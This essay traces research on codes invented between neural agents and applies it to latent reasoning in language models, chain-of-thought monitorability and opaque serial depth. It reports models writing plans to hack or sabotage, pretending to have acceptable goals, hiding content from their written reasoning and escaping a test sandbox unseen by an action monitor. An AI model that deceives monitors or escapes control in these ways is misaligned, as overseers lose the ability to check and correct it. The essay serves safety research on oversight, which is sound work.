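# What invented languages between AI agents suggest about monitoring reasoning that is not in words

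## Signalling games, written reasoning and monitors

Emergent communication is the study of codes that neural networks invent when researchers reward them for cooperating but do not teach them a language. The field took its present form between 2016 and 2018. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024) reviews 181 publications on it. In a typical experiment, one network receives a picture and sends a few symbols to a second network, and both score a point if the second picks out the right picture. Some researchers wanted to learn how human language could have arisen, and others wanted machines that could coordinate with each other and eventually with people.

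Language models, the systems behind chatbots, have mostly done their longer reasoning in ordinary text, which people can read and check. Researchers are also building models that do part of their reasoning in lists of numbers inside the network. Nobody assigns those numbers a meaning. They come to mean whatever helps the model succeed in training, much as symbols in an invented code get their meaning. If the resemblance is close enough, a decade of work on invented codes could help predict how hard this kind of reasoning will be to check.

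### Lewis's game

The philosopher David Lewis set out the basic signalling game in his 1969 book *Convention*. A sender observes which of several states the world is in and sends a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and acts. Each state has one correct act, and both players earn the same payoff if the receiver performs it and nothing otherwise.

The Philosophers' Magazine tells the smallest version of the game with the sexton of the Old North Church in Boston, who can see whether British troops are coming by land or by sea and can hang one lantern or two in the belfry. The colonists across the water see the lanterns and prepare for one kind of attack or the other. Suppose the sexton always uses different signals for different attacks, and the colonists always respond differently to different signals. Each side then has two strategies, and the payoffs look like this:

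| | Colonists: one lantern means land, two mean sea | Colonists: one lantern means sea, two mean land |
|---|---|---|
| **Sexton: one for land, two for sea** | 1 | 0 |
| **Sexton: two for land, one for sea** | 0 | 1 |

Two of the four combinations work perfectly, and swapping the signals on both sides turns one into the other without changing the payoffs. Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, attributes the purely conventional meaning in Lewis's game to this symmetry, since nothing about one lantern makes it a better signal for land than for sea. Lewis's general definition includes the same idea. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) explains, he counts a regularity in behaviour as a convention only if people would have been just as content to follow some alternative, provided everyone else followed it too. He also required the participants to know all this about one another,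 which is a demanding condition for a neural network. The philosopher Tyler Burge's version fits machines better. He argued in 1975 that people can follow a convention without knowing that any alternative exists, because the arbitrariness lies in the situation rather than in their heads.

A British spy who sees one lantern on the first night learns nothing from it. After comparing lanterns with landings for a few nights, the spy knows the code. The sexton and the colonists share a private convention, a meaning known to agents trained together but not to outsiders. An outsider can sometimes work it out, but only with something to compare the signals against. The zeros in the table are cases where the lanterns track the troops perfectly but the colonists prepare for the wrong attack every time, so a signal can carry plenty of information even when its receiver uses it badly.

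Very simple learners can arrive at a code. In one model, the sexton has an urn for land and an urn for sea, each starting with a one-lantern ball and a two-lantern ball. The colonists have an urn for each signal, each starting with a land ball and a sea ball. The sexton draws at random from the urn for the state he sees, and the colonists draw at random from the urn for the signal they see. Each side then puts its ball back and, if the colonists prepared correctly, adds another of the same kind. Skyrms reports a proof that when the two states are equally likely, this process ends with probability one in one of the two perfect codes, and which one is a matter of chance.

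The guarantee is limited. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008) collects results on populations in which more successful strategies spread. If there are two states and one is much more likely, a population can settle into always doing the act that suits the likely state, with the receivers ignoring the signal and the senders ignoring the state. With three states, it can settle on a code that uses one signal for two of them and leaves another signal unused. Neither senders nor receivers can improve the outcome by changing alone, so even players with identical interests can get stuck without a code that distinguishes every state.

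### Two networks and a shared reward

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which training changes little by little to improve some score. Researchers turned Lewis's game into an experiment by putting one network in the sexton's place and another in the colonists'. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016) did this with photographs in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*.

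1. The program drew two photographs of different things, say a dog and a car, from a pool covering 463 kinds of object, and marked one as the target. An image-recognition network, trained beforehand, turned each photograph into a vector, which is just a list of numbers.
2. The sender network took in both vectors, always with the target first, and computed a probability for every symbol in a vocabulary of 10 or 100. The program drew one symbol according to those probabilities.
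3. The receiver network took in the symbol and the two image vectors, in random order so that position gave nothing away. It measured how well the symbol matched each image and picked one.
4. Both networks earned 1 if the receiver had picked the target and 0 if it had not.
5. A training rule adjusted the weights of both networks so that choices which had earned a reward became more likely.

At the start the symbols mean nothing. During training, the two networks settle on a mapping from meanings to messages, which is their learned code. After 50,000 training games, the pairs in this experiment succeeded 99 or 100 per cent of the time, whichever design of sender they used. One design did so with only two symbols, even when it had 100 available and 463 kinds of object to describe. This was possible because the receiver only ever had to choose between two pictures, and one yes-or-no distinction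 can be enough for that. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) later remarked in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* that a crude comparison of the two images' brightness might be enough. A near-perfect score therefore shows that the messages conveyed some distinction, but not whether anyone would recognise that distinction as a word.

Games like this, where the receiver has to identify what the sender saw, are called referential games. They have two main variants. In the picking variant, the receiver chooses the target from a set of candidates, as above. In the reconstruction variant, it must rebuild the sender's input from the message alone. John Batali ran an early example in 1998. His sender turned a string of binary digits standing for a simple phrase such as "you smile" into a sequence of characters, and his receiver had to recover the original digits.

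How much information a message must carry depends on the variant of the game. A receiver that reconstructs the input needs everything about it that affects the score, while one that picks the input from a set of candidates needs only enough to rule out the others. Havrylov and Titov (2017), in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, made picking harder by showing the receiver 128 images and hiding the 127 wrong ones from the sender. If the sender could see all 128, seven binary digits would be enough to identify the target. Because it could not, it had to describe the target in a way that would distinguish it from whatever other images the receiver might see.

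### Symbols and vectors

Messages can travel over two kinds of channel. A discrete channel carries symbols from a fixed list, one at a time or in strings. A continuous channel carries a vector, whose entries can take any value in a range. The choice of channel affects how the agents can be trained. Standard training computes a gradient, which records how a slight change in each weight would alter the error, by working backwards from the output through every step of the calculation. The gradient can pass back through a vector but not through a sampled symbol, because the sender either sent that symbol or did not, so there is no slight change to measure.

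One way round the obstacle is to learn from reward alone. If a message led to success, the training rule makes that message more likely next time. This is slow, since the sender learns only whether a round went well, not which part of the message was responsible. Havrylov and Titov allowed strings of up to 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000, which gives about 10 to the power 56 possible messages. The receiver is also still learning, so a good message can go unrewarded because the receiver cannot yet act on it.

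*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) describes a small case in which agents cannot develop a code by learning from reward alone. Two agents each see a random binary digit. The sender passes on one digit, the receiver acts, and the reward is +1 or −1 depending on whether the sum of the two observed digits and the action is even or odd. Before the agents share a code, the receiver's actions are unrelated to what the sender saw, so every message earns zero on average and reward gives the sender no basis for choosing between them. A gradient passed back from the receiver avoids this problem because it depends on what the receiver saw and did in that round, so the contributions from different rounds do not cancel out.

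Another way round the obstacle keeps the symbols but approximates the sampling with something smooth. Havrylov and Titov used a technique called the Gumbel-softmax. If the sender gives symbol *k* the probability *p*ₖ, the program adds a random number *g*ₖ to log *p*ₖ, divides by a "temperature" τ, and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

*w*ₖ = exp((log *p*ₖ + *g*ₖ)/τ) / Σᵢ exp((log *p*ᵢ + *g*ᵢ)/τ)

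The result is a blend of symbols, which is closer to a single symbol at lower temperatures. Gradients can pass through a blend, but a blend can also carry far more information than a symbol. When networks trained on blends had to use real symbols in testing, their success rate fell by up to 20 per cent. The "straight-through" version avoids this problem by sending only the symbol with the largest share and treating the message as a blend only when calculating the gradient. This makes the gradient slightly wrong, but after 400 updates it pointed in broadly the right direction more than 99 per cent of the time. Training on reward alone usually took five times as many updates and produced less effective codes, although it did better when messages were one symbol long.

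None of this is necessary with a continuous channel. *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus, 2016) describes a system called CommNet, in which every agent keeps a vector and, at each communication step, updates it using the average of the other agents' vectors. In a test with simulated cars crossing a junction, each driver could see only the neighbouring squares. With the simplest type of network, 20.6 per cent of runs ended in a collision when the cars could not communicate, 15.8 per cent when they exchanged discrete symbols, and 2.2 per cent when they exchanged vectors. The vectors may not explain all of the improvement, because the symbol-using agents had to learn their messages from reward while the vector-using agents had gradients. Havrylov and Titov's comparison shows how much that difference can matter by itself. On a harder map with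 four connected junctions, the collision rates were much closer, at 26.9, 28.2 and 22.5 per cent respectively.

Foerster and colleagues combined the two kinds of channel. In their method, DIAL, agents exchange real numbers during training, so gradients run from receiver to sender. After training, the program converts each number to 1 if it is above zero and to 0 otherwise. The researchers also added random noise to the messages during training. The noise made small differences between values useless, so the agents learned to send values near two well-separated extremes, which survived the conversion to 1s and 0s. In one test, each agent saw a handwritten digit and had to guess its partner's digit after they exchanged four one-bit messages. DIAL solved the task, but the same agents failed when trained on reward alone, a method the paper calls RIAL.

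The researchers could then read the code by sampling a thousand games and tabulating which bits an agent sent for which digit. They found a binary numbering of the digits. The table was short because four bits allow only sixteen messages. Nobody can tabulate vectors that way. Sukhbaatar and colleagues had to project the cars' vectors onto a two-dimensional plot and look for clusters to see what the cars were exchanging. Many of the vectors were close to zero, which suggests that the agents communicated little most of the time.

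A continuous channel also makes talking harder to distinguish from thinking. Sukhbaatar and colleagues noted that, because their agents all shared one reward, they could equally be described as separate agents or as parts of one larger network. Lazaridou and Baroni went further, saying that a vector passed between two networks is another layer of one large network, and that only a discrete bottleneck makes the set-up genuinely multi-agent.

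### Reasoning in writing

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before answering a hard question, it can write out its reasoning to itself, in text called a chain of thought. Developers train reasoning models to do this. In the simplest form of this training, they reward only the final answer.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper with contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, pointed out that this kind of training treats the chain of thought much as it treats activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output. Training changes the chain of thought only through its contribution to a rewarded answer. The chain of thought is therefore worth reading, because it may contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as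 a plan to cheat.

The reader is a monitor, meaning a person, model or classifier that examines a system's reasoning, activations or actions for signs of a problem. The monitorability of a property of a model's behaviour is how reliably the monitor can detect it from what the monitor is allowed to see. Korbak and colleagues had in mind an automated monitor that reads the chain of thought and flags suspicious cases, so that the developer can block the action, replace it with a safer one or look more closely. Researchers had already caught models writing "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" before hacking or sabotaging, and such monitors could catch misbehaviour that watching actions alone would miss. Chains of thought have also revealed when models were only pretending to have acceptable goals and when they realised they were being tested.

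Models often put such things in writing without needing to, but that tendency can disappear. A firmer argument rests on the design of the Transformer, which nearly all leading language models used when the paper appeared. In a Transformer, information moves upward through a fixed stack of layers as the model produces each token, and results computed near the top can return to the bottom only through the token the model writes. A calculation with more successive steps than the stack has layers must therefore pass through the text. So for hard enough tasks the chain of thought serves as working memory, and a model that needs a long plan to do serious harm would have to write some of it down.

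Monitoring written reasoning works only if someone can understand it. Korbak and colleagues conceded that a model could in principle give ordinary tokens entirely different meanings that no one could decode. They thought current models were unlikely to do this, because the models had first learned from huge amounts of human text and carried its habits into their reasoning. Lazaridou's networks had no such habits. Korbak and colleagues did not assume that this advantage for monitoring would be permanent. They cited experiments from 2020 and 2022 in which training for results had pulled language models away from legible English, and they warned that much more training of this sort could do the same to chains of thought. Even a readable chain of thought can leave out the incriminating part, and a harmful act that takes little reasoning may leave no written trace.

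They also warned about latent reasoning, in which a model carries its reasoning from step to step in internal vectors instead of written tokens. The argument from the Transformer's design depends on long calculations having to pass through text. With latent reasoning they no longer have to, so a monitor that reads text may have nothing to read.

### Neuralese

Many people call reasoning that is not in words "neuralese", a term that came from research on communication between agents. In 2017 Jacob Andreas, Anca Dragan and Dan Klein gave that name to the vectors that cooperating agents pass to one another, in a paper on how to translate them. In 2025 *AI 2027*, a forecasting scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, used it for reasoning that a language model keeps in vectors and never writes down. Dragan and Kokotajlo were both among Korbak's co-authors.

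The word "neuralese" fits both cases because training for success shapes a vector that one stage of computation produces and a later stage uses, and no one tells either stage what the vector should mean. But the older neuralese passed between small agents that had never learned a language, while the newer kind arises inside models trained on large amounts of human text. Most of the experiments also concern discrete symbols, the kind of message that latent reasoning resembles least. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (2024) includes continuous channels only when their structure, or that of the code they carry, is itself of interest. It is therefore an open question whether what researchers learned about codes between agents holds for the vectors inside a single model.

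## How reasoning moves from words into vectors

Even a language model that writes out its reasoning does most of its computing in vectors. For each token, a vector passes through the model's layers, and each layer changes it slightly. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and the vector at any point along the way is called a hidden state. The model uses the final hidden state to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program draws a token from these probabilities to start the next pass.

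The model also keeps a cache of intermediate results for every earlier token, which later tokens can read. But as Wang, Cai and colleagues explain in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (2026), these results only move up through the layers. A result computed at layer 30 is available only to layers above 30, so it can never return to the bottom for another full round of processing. That is why, as Korbak and colleagues argued, long calculations have to pass through text.

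Reasoning can happen outside the text in several ways, which are easy to confuse. A model can get better at reasoning within a single forward pass. Its designers can run the same layers several times before each token, which makes the pass deeper. Or they can feed a vector from one step into the next, so that a chain of reasoning of any length need never be put into words. Journalists and researchers have used "neuralese" for the last two methods, but only the third is latent reasoning in the strict sense. Each vector fed into the next step is called a latent state.

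### Coconut, CODI and SIM-CoT

Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", in 2024. The team included Sainbayar Sukhbaatar, who had built CommNet, the system of cars exchanging vectors at a junction, eight years earlier. Coconut makes a small change to a language model. In latent mode, the program feeds the model's top hidden state back in as the next input, where a word's vector would normally go, instead of sampling a token. After a set number of these steps, the model returns to ordinary text and gives its answer.

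Training is difficult because nobody has examples of correct latent states. Hao and colleagues started with problems that had written solutions and gradually removed the written steps. For example, a problem might ask how many eggs are unbroken if three boxes hold a dozen each and five eggs are broken. The written solution has two steps: 3 × 12 = 36, then 36 − 5 = 31.

1. The model learns from the question, both written steps and the answer.
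2. The program deletes the first step and puts one or more latent states in its place. The model still has to produce the second step and the answer.
3. The program deletes the second step too, which leaves only latent states between the question and the answer.

At every stage, training scores only the text that remains, so nothing requires a latent state to stand for 36. The gradient runs back from that text through the latent states, and the model learns to produce whatever vectors lead to the right text. CommNet's cars learned what to send each other in much the same way, although they started untrained, while a Coconut model starts with English and some practice at the written solution.

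CODI, from 2025, replaces the gradual deletion with self-distillation, which means training a model to imitate itself. The model works through each problem twice, once with written reasoning and once with a fixed number of latent states. An extra term in the training error pulls the hidden states of the latent run towards those of the written run at a single position, the token just before the answer. Because the term applies only at that position, the earlier latent states can take any form that works.

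SIM-CoT, also from 2025, reports that training could become unstable as latent states were added, and that the states became too similar to hold distinct steps. Its solution is to train the model with a decoder, a second network that must rebuild each written step from the latent state that replaced it. From the first latent state in the egg problem, the decoder would have to produce "3 × 12 = 36". The gradient from the decoder's errors passes back through the latent state to the model, which learns to make states from which the step can be rebuilt. The decoder is removed after training, so it adds no computation when the model is used.

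Of these methods, SIM-CoT is the best suited to reading latent states, because it ties every state to a sentence. Coconut ties its states to written reasoning only through the curriculum, and CODI does so only at the end. Even with SIM-CoT, the model might compute its answer from other information in the same vector.

### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth transformer, passes its hidden state through the same block of layers several times before it generates a token. A model that runs its 20 layers three times does as much computation as a 60-layer model but has a third of the weights. Designers often loop only the middle layers. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, traces the idea from the Universal Transformer of 2018 to recent models such as ByteDance's Ouro.

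Training uses the usual next-token prediction objective, and the gradient passes back through all the loops. Some developers vary the number of loops during training so that they can change it afterwards. In one such model, extra loops stopped helping sooner on simple science questions than on school maths problems.

The last loop still outputs a token. The model starts the next pass from that token and the cache, and no hidden state goes from the top of one pass to the bottom of the next. The longest calculation that avoids the text is therefore one pass through all the loops, however long the answer is.

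### A vector beside every word

The full-bandwidth transformer of Wang and colleagues keeps the written token and adds a vector to it. At each step the program draws a token as usual, but it also keeps the top hidden state from which it drew that token. It then fuses the two into the next input:

*e*ₜ ⊗ *h*ₜ₋₁ = *W*ᴴ*h*ₜ₋₁ ⊙ σ(*W*ᴳ*e*ₜ)

Here *e*ₜ is the vector for the token, *h*ₜ₋₁ is the hidden state, and *W*ᴴ and *W*ᴳ are tables of learned weights. The function σ squashes each number to between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The token therefore scales each entry of the weighted hidden state by a factor between 0 and 1. If the weighted hidden state is (2, −1, 4) and the token's factors are (0.5, 1, 0), the next input is (1, −1, 0). The researchers chose this form because they suspected that, if they added the two vectors instead, the model would learn to ignore the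 hidden state and rely on the token. Their small-scale tests of addition showed no sign of that.

Such a model is easy to run, since the fusion adds less than one per cent to the computation in a forward pass, but it is hard to train. Ordinary training is fast because it handles every position in a passage at once. With feedback, each position needs the finished hidden state of the one before, so training would have to proceed token by token. Wang and colleagues avoid this by going over the same passage several times.

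1. The model processes the whole passage in the ordinary way, and the program keeps the top hidden state at every position.
2. The program shifts those hidden states one place to the right, fuses each with the token there, and runs the whole passage again.
3. For a third pass it does the same with the new hidden states.

The training error is the ordinary error on the first pass plus the average error on the later passes. Gradients flow from later passes into earlier ones, so a wrong prediction at one position changes how the model computes the vector at the previous position.

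Extra passes require more computation, so three quarters of the training used one pass. When the remaining quarter used two, the model did well at first but became unstable once the feedback ran for more steps than it had in training. Switching 3 per cent of the training to three passes fixed this, and the error stayed flat through 30 rounds of feedback. Wang and colleagues do not know why three passes are enough.

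They trained models with a billion weights on up to 400 billion tokens. By their main estimate, a model with the feedback matched, or nearly matched, ordinary models trained on roughly 1.5 times as much text. With two or three passes over the prompt, it matched ordinary models trained on twice as much. On some mathematics and programming tasks, it came close to models trained on up to five times as much. It also often wrote shorter reasoning, as one would expect if the vectors held results that the model would otherwise have had to write down. Shorter reasoning is faster to produce, but a monitor would be reading fluent text with some of the working missing.

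### How much a vector could carry

A token drawn from a vocabulary of size |V| can carry at most log₂|V| bits, which is 17 bits for a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens. A vector of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each can carry at most 65,536 bits, so a model would have to write about 3,900 tokens to match the capacity of one such vector.

Neither figure measures how much capacity a model uses. If a model gives the next word a probability of 0.9 and then writes it, the word carries only about 0.15 bits. The gap between capacity and use can be far wider for a vector, because two vectors that differ in the last decimal place of one entry count as different messages even if the difference has no effect on any later layer. When Foerster and colleagues added noise to their agents' channel, the agents ended up sending values near two extremes, so each number carried about one bit. At that rate, the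 vector above would carry about 4,000 bits. One of Lazaridou's senders used only two of its hundred symbols because two were enough to win.

The vector also carries no new information, in the sense that anyone with the weights and the transcript could recompute it. Fixed weights compute each latent state from the question, the tokens so far and the earlier latent states. Whereas a message in a signalling game gives the receiver information that only the sender had, a latent state passes the results of earlier computation to the next step, which saves the model from repeating that work or using tokens to record it. A developer who wants to monitor such a model can therefore obtain the vectors easily, but it is difficult to know what they mean.

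### Opaque serial depth

In 2026, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a measure called opaque serial depth. It measures how long a calculation can run before any of it has to appear in text, which is separate from the channel's bandwidth. They treat everything the system computes as a network of small operations and look for the longest path through it that never passes through an "interpretable bottleneck". Written tokens would normally be such a bottleneck, but hidden states would not.

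That leaves open which tokens deserve to count, since a model could write tokens that mean nothing to anyone else. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has published a version of the measure that tries to settle this. It counts a point in the computation as rooted in natural language only under these conditions:

- The model's first training taught it to imitate material that people can understand at that point. Code and images count as well as prose.
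- The model outputs only tokens whose meanings came from that training, apart from a few with a plain assigned meaning, such as a marker for the end of the text. This rules out Coconut and the full-bandwidth transformer, along with Abstract Chain-of-Thought, in which a model reasons in newly added tokens.
- Nobody has altered the model so that it treats the tokens as some other kind of data, for instance as a coded copy of its own activations.

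Redwood adds that no gradient should pass back through the token during training, though it thinks the other conditions probably ensure this already. This matters because, as in the signalling games, a gradient can push a vector in any direction that helps the next stage, whether or not the result means anything to a person. Learning from reward, by contrast, mostly selects among things that a model trained on human text might have written anyway.

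The conditions are deliberately lenient about later changes to a model, so text still counts even if training on rewards has made it illegible. A chain of thought could turn into gibberish without changing the model's depth, so the measure cannot detect the drift away from English that Korbak and colleagues feared. This leniency lets a developer calculate the depth from a model's design before training begins.

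For an ordinary transformer, Redwood gives the approximate formula

depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ context⌉ + 17)

where the width is the number of entries in the hidden state, the context is the number of tokens the model can take in, and the brackets round up. The logarithms come from counting operations that combine two numbers at a time, since adding up 8,192 numbers in pairs takes 13 rounds. Take a model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens. Its depth is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,160. Looping multiplies that by the number of loops, and handing vectors across steps multiplies it by the number of steps.

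| The same 60 layers, used in different ways | Longest calculation without readable text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, 1,000 written tokens of reasoning | 5,160 |
| Looped four times before each token, 1,000 written tokens | 20,640 |
| Coconut-style model, 1,000 latent states | 5,160,000 |
| Full-bandwidth transformer, 1,000 written tokens, each with a vector | 5,160,000 |

For comparison, Redwood found no openly available model that reasons in text and has a depth above 17,000. A looped model can stay within that limit or exceed it. A 60-layer block run twice is no deeper than an ordinary model with 120 layers.

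The last row of the table is consistent with Wang and colleagues' point that the feedback in their design adds no depth in the long run. An ordinary model that writes 1,000 tokens also performs about five million operations in sequence, but its progress has to pass through a written token every 5,160 operations. In the full-bandwidth transformer, information can bypass each token through the vector beside it.

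Redwood admits that the measure has flaws. It gives the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro a high depth because of long sequences of trivial operations, which Redwood regards as a fault in the definition. The measure also may not change much when agents that are already deeply recurrent switch from talking to each other in English to exchanging vectors, even though that switch matters for systems of many agents.

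### The argument over Astra

This was mostly a research topic until 1 September 2026, when *The Information* reported that OpenAI's forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, used recurrent depth. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, attributes the report to an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. Kahn (2026) wrote in *Fortune* that the technique applied to part of the architecture. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought that, if the report was right, this might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

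Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. If his figure is right, Astra belongs with the looped models in the table, far from the bottom two rows. It would still have to write down the results of any long calculation, so "neuralese" would be the wrong word for it.

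According to Hashim, some critics replied that no company should weaken monitoring for the sake of performance, even slightly. Others were thinking about the next model. The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses from Pachocki's figure that Astra runs three or four loops, and treats a possible increase in that number as the important question. Adding layers to an ordinary model makes training slower and more expensive, which has limited depth, but loops may be cheaper to add. Redwood Research calculates that even doubling depth through looping would equal years of growth at the pace of ordinary models, so a change "within a factor of two" could still be a large increase.

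The people involved had already partly agreed on the principle. Pachocki co-wrote the paper with Korbak and colleagues that asked developers to consider how their design decisions would affect monitorability. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that the paper also asked developers to evaluate monitorability and report the results, and that under the EU's code of practice such reports are filed with the AI Office.

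Astra's written reasoning was less useful to monitors than that of earlier OpenAI models, but it is less clear whether looping is the cause. Raschka argues that reusing layers does not by itself suppress a chain of thought, and that a larger model without loops would also need to write less. In his longer article, he attributes the shorter reasoning to better models making fewer mistakes and backtracking less. He notes that GPT-5.6 Luna needs 80 per cent more tokens than the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance, yet nobody calls Sol less interpretable. Redwood considers the cause unclear but thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth having contributed significantly. Outsiders would need a version of Astra trained without loops to separate the effect of looping from the effect of the model being better.

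### What models can do without writing

In his reply, quoted by Reece (2026) in *Astra*, Pachocki had also conceded that monitoring of written reasoning was fragile and getting worse, for reasons that did not depend on changes of architecture. OpenAI published the details on 10 November in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which Pachocki co-wrote.

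The study used two indirect measures of monitorability: how much a model can do without a chain of thought, and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains. Models with lower perplexity, meaning they predicted ordinary text better before any later training, could do more without a chain of thought. Training on rewards and on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its chain of thought. OpenAI called both measures imperfect but concluded that its models would become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grew more intelligent.

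The connection with perplexity is a problem because lowering perplexity is much of what developers mean by building a better model. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draws the same connection from wider evidence and asks every leading developer to publish the relationship for its own models. The findings support Pachocki's claim that monitoring would be weakening even without looping. They don't rule out looping as a further cause, since OpenAI also found that some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing its reasoning out.

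The UK AI Security Institute measured the same ability in models from several developers. Its report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026), found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that Astra, without writing any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the hardest that any earlier model in the tests had solved would take about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, but the jump is large, and it fits poorly with Pachocki's reassurance about depth. A better model can evidently do much more within a limit on the number of operations in a row.

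This reasoning happens inside a single pass, or a looped one, and doesn't require a code that runs from one step to the next. The experiments on invented languages are therefore less relevant to it than to Coconut or the full-bandwidth transformer, where training shapes a message that one step produces and the next step uses.

The institute also asked models to leave specified content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words, and the tests covered only models explicitly told to do it. A monitor that cannot rely on the text has to rely on the model's actions, and results for that kind of monitoring had also worsened. In a simulated sandbox, an enclosure meant to limit what a model can reach, a monitor watched only the models' actions. At the weakest level of protection, 45 per cent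 of the escapes attempted by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The Mythos model tested was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the figure excludes the 64 per cent of trials in which it refused to try. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

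## Compositionality: what it means and what it does not guarantee

Someone who knows the words "red" and "circle" can understand "red circle" without having seen one. Linguists call this property compositionality: the meaning of a message depends on the meanings of its parts and how they combine.

Compositionality determines how large a dictionary someone needs to read an unknown code. Suppose a sender describes objects that come in 100 colours and 100 shapes. If one part of each message stands for the colour and another for the shape, a dictionary of 200 entries covers all 10,000 objects. If each message has meaning only as a whole, the dictionary needs 10,000 entries.

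Success at a task does not require compositionality. The lanterns in the Old North Church worked even though each signal was a complete message with no parts to combine.

Generalisation is success on inputs that were absent from training. In this field, the new inputs are usually new combinations of familiar attributes. For example, researchers might train agents on blue triangles and red circles, then test them on a blue circle. Agents with a compositional code could pass by combining their signals for "blue" and "circle", so researchers have often taken success on such tests as a sign of compositionality. In *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages*, Bailey, Child and Weyde (2026) found that 26 of the 35 studies they compared used generalisation as a measure of compositionality.

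Readability is also separate from compositionality. A spy could learn the lantern code in a few nights because it had only two messages. A code with a separate symbol for each of 100 colours and 100 shapes is perfectly compositional, but a stranger would understand none of it without examples to compare it with.

### Two codes for four objects

Suppose the only objects are red or blue circles and squares, and two pairs of agents have settled on these codes:

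| Object | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | aa | aa |
| Red square | ab | ab |
| Blue circle | ba | bb |
| Blue square | bb | ba |

Both codes give every object its own message, so agents using either one can win every game. In Code A, the first symbol gives the colour and the second gives the shape. In Code B, the first symbol still gives the colour, but the second means nothing alone, since "a" is the second symbol for both a red circle and a blue square. To find the shape, a reader has to compare the two symbols. If they match, the object is a circle.

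The most common numerical measure of compositionality is topographic similarity, or topsim. Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018), in *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*, took it from research on the evolution of language. It tests whether similar meanings have similar messages. For every pair of inputs, the researcher counts the attributes on which they differ, then counts the edits (inserting, deleting or replacing a symbol) that turn one message into the other. Topsim is the rank correlation ρ between the two lists:

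topsim = ρ(distances between meanings, distances between messages)

The four objects make six pairs, four differing in one attribute and two in both. In Code A, two messages always differ in as many symbols as their objects differ in attributes, so topsim is 1. In Code B, a red circle and a blue square differ in both attributes, but their messages, aa and ba, are one edit apart. A red circle and a blue circle differ only in colour, but their messages, aa and bb, are two edits apart. Topsim, the correlation over all six pairs, is −0.5.

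Topsim can detect that a code has structure without identifying what kind. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, added two more specific measures. Positional disentanglement, or posdis, tests whether each position in the message is devoted to a single attribute:

posdis = (1/*L*) Σⱼ [*I*(*s*ⱼ; first attribute) − *I*(*s*ⱼ; second attribute)] / *H*(*s*ⱼ)

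Here *L* is the length of the message and *s*ⱼ is the symbol in position *j*. *I* is mutual information, the number of bits of information the symbol gives about an attribute. The "first attribute" is the one the symbol carries the most information about, and the "second attribute" is the one it carries the next most about. Dividing by *H*(*s*ⱼ), the symbol's entropy, keeps the result between 0 and 1. Code A scores 1. Code B averages 0.5, because its first position scores 1 and its second scores 0, since the second symbol gives no information about either attribute alone.

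Bag-of-symbols disentanglement, or bosdis, ignores the order of symbols, so it treats "cats and dogs" and "dogs and cats" as the same message. It uses the same formula, but with the number of times a given symbol occurs in the message instead of the symbol in each position, and it averages over the vocabulary instead of over positions. Code A scores 0, because ab and ba have the same symbol counts. Code B scores about 0.33, because a message with one "a" and one "b" always means a square. Bosdis therefore ranks the two codes in the opposite order.

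Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, proposed building a compositional imitation of the code and measuring how far it falls short. The researcher chooses a distance δ and a rule ∗ for combining parts, gives each basic concept a vector η, and adjusts the vectors until the combinations are as close as possible to the real messages. For a red circle, the imitation is η(red) ∗ η(circle). Tree reconstruction error, or TRE, is the average distance that remains:

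TRE = min over η of the average of δ(real message, imitation)

We can apply this to the two codes by writing "a" as 0 and "b" as 1 and using addition as the rule. Adding the vectors reproduces Code A exactly if red is (0, 0), blue is (1, 0), circle is (0, 0) and square is (0, 1). No choice of vectors reproduces the second symbol of Code B, and the best fit is off by half a symbol on average.

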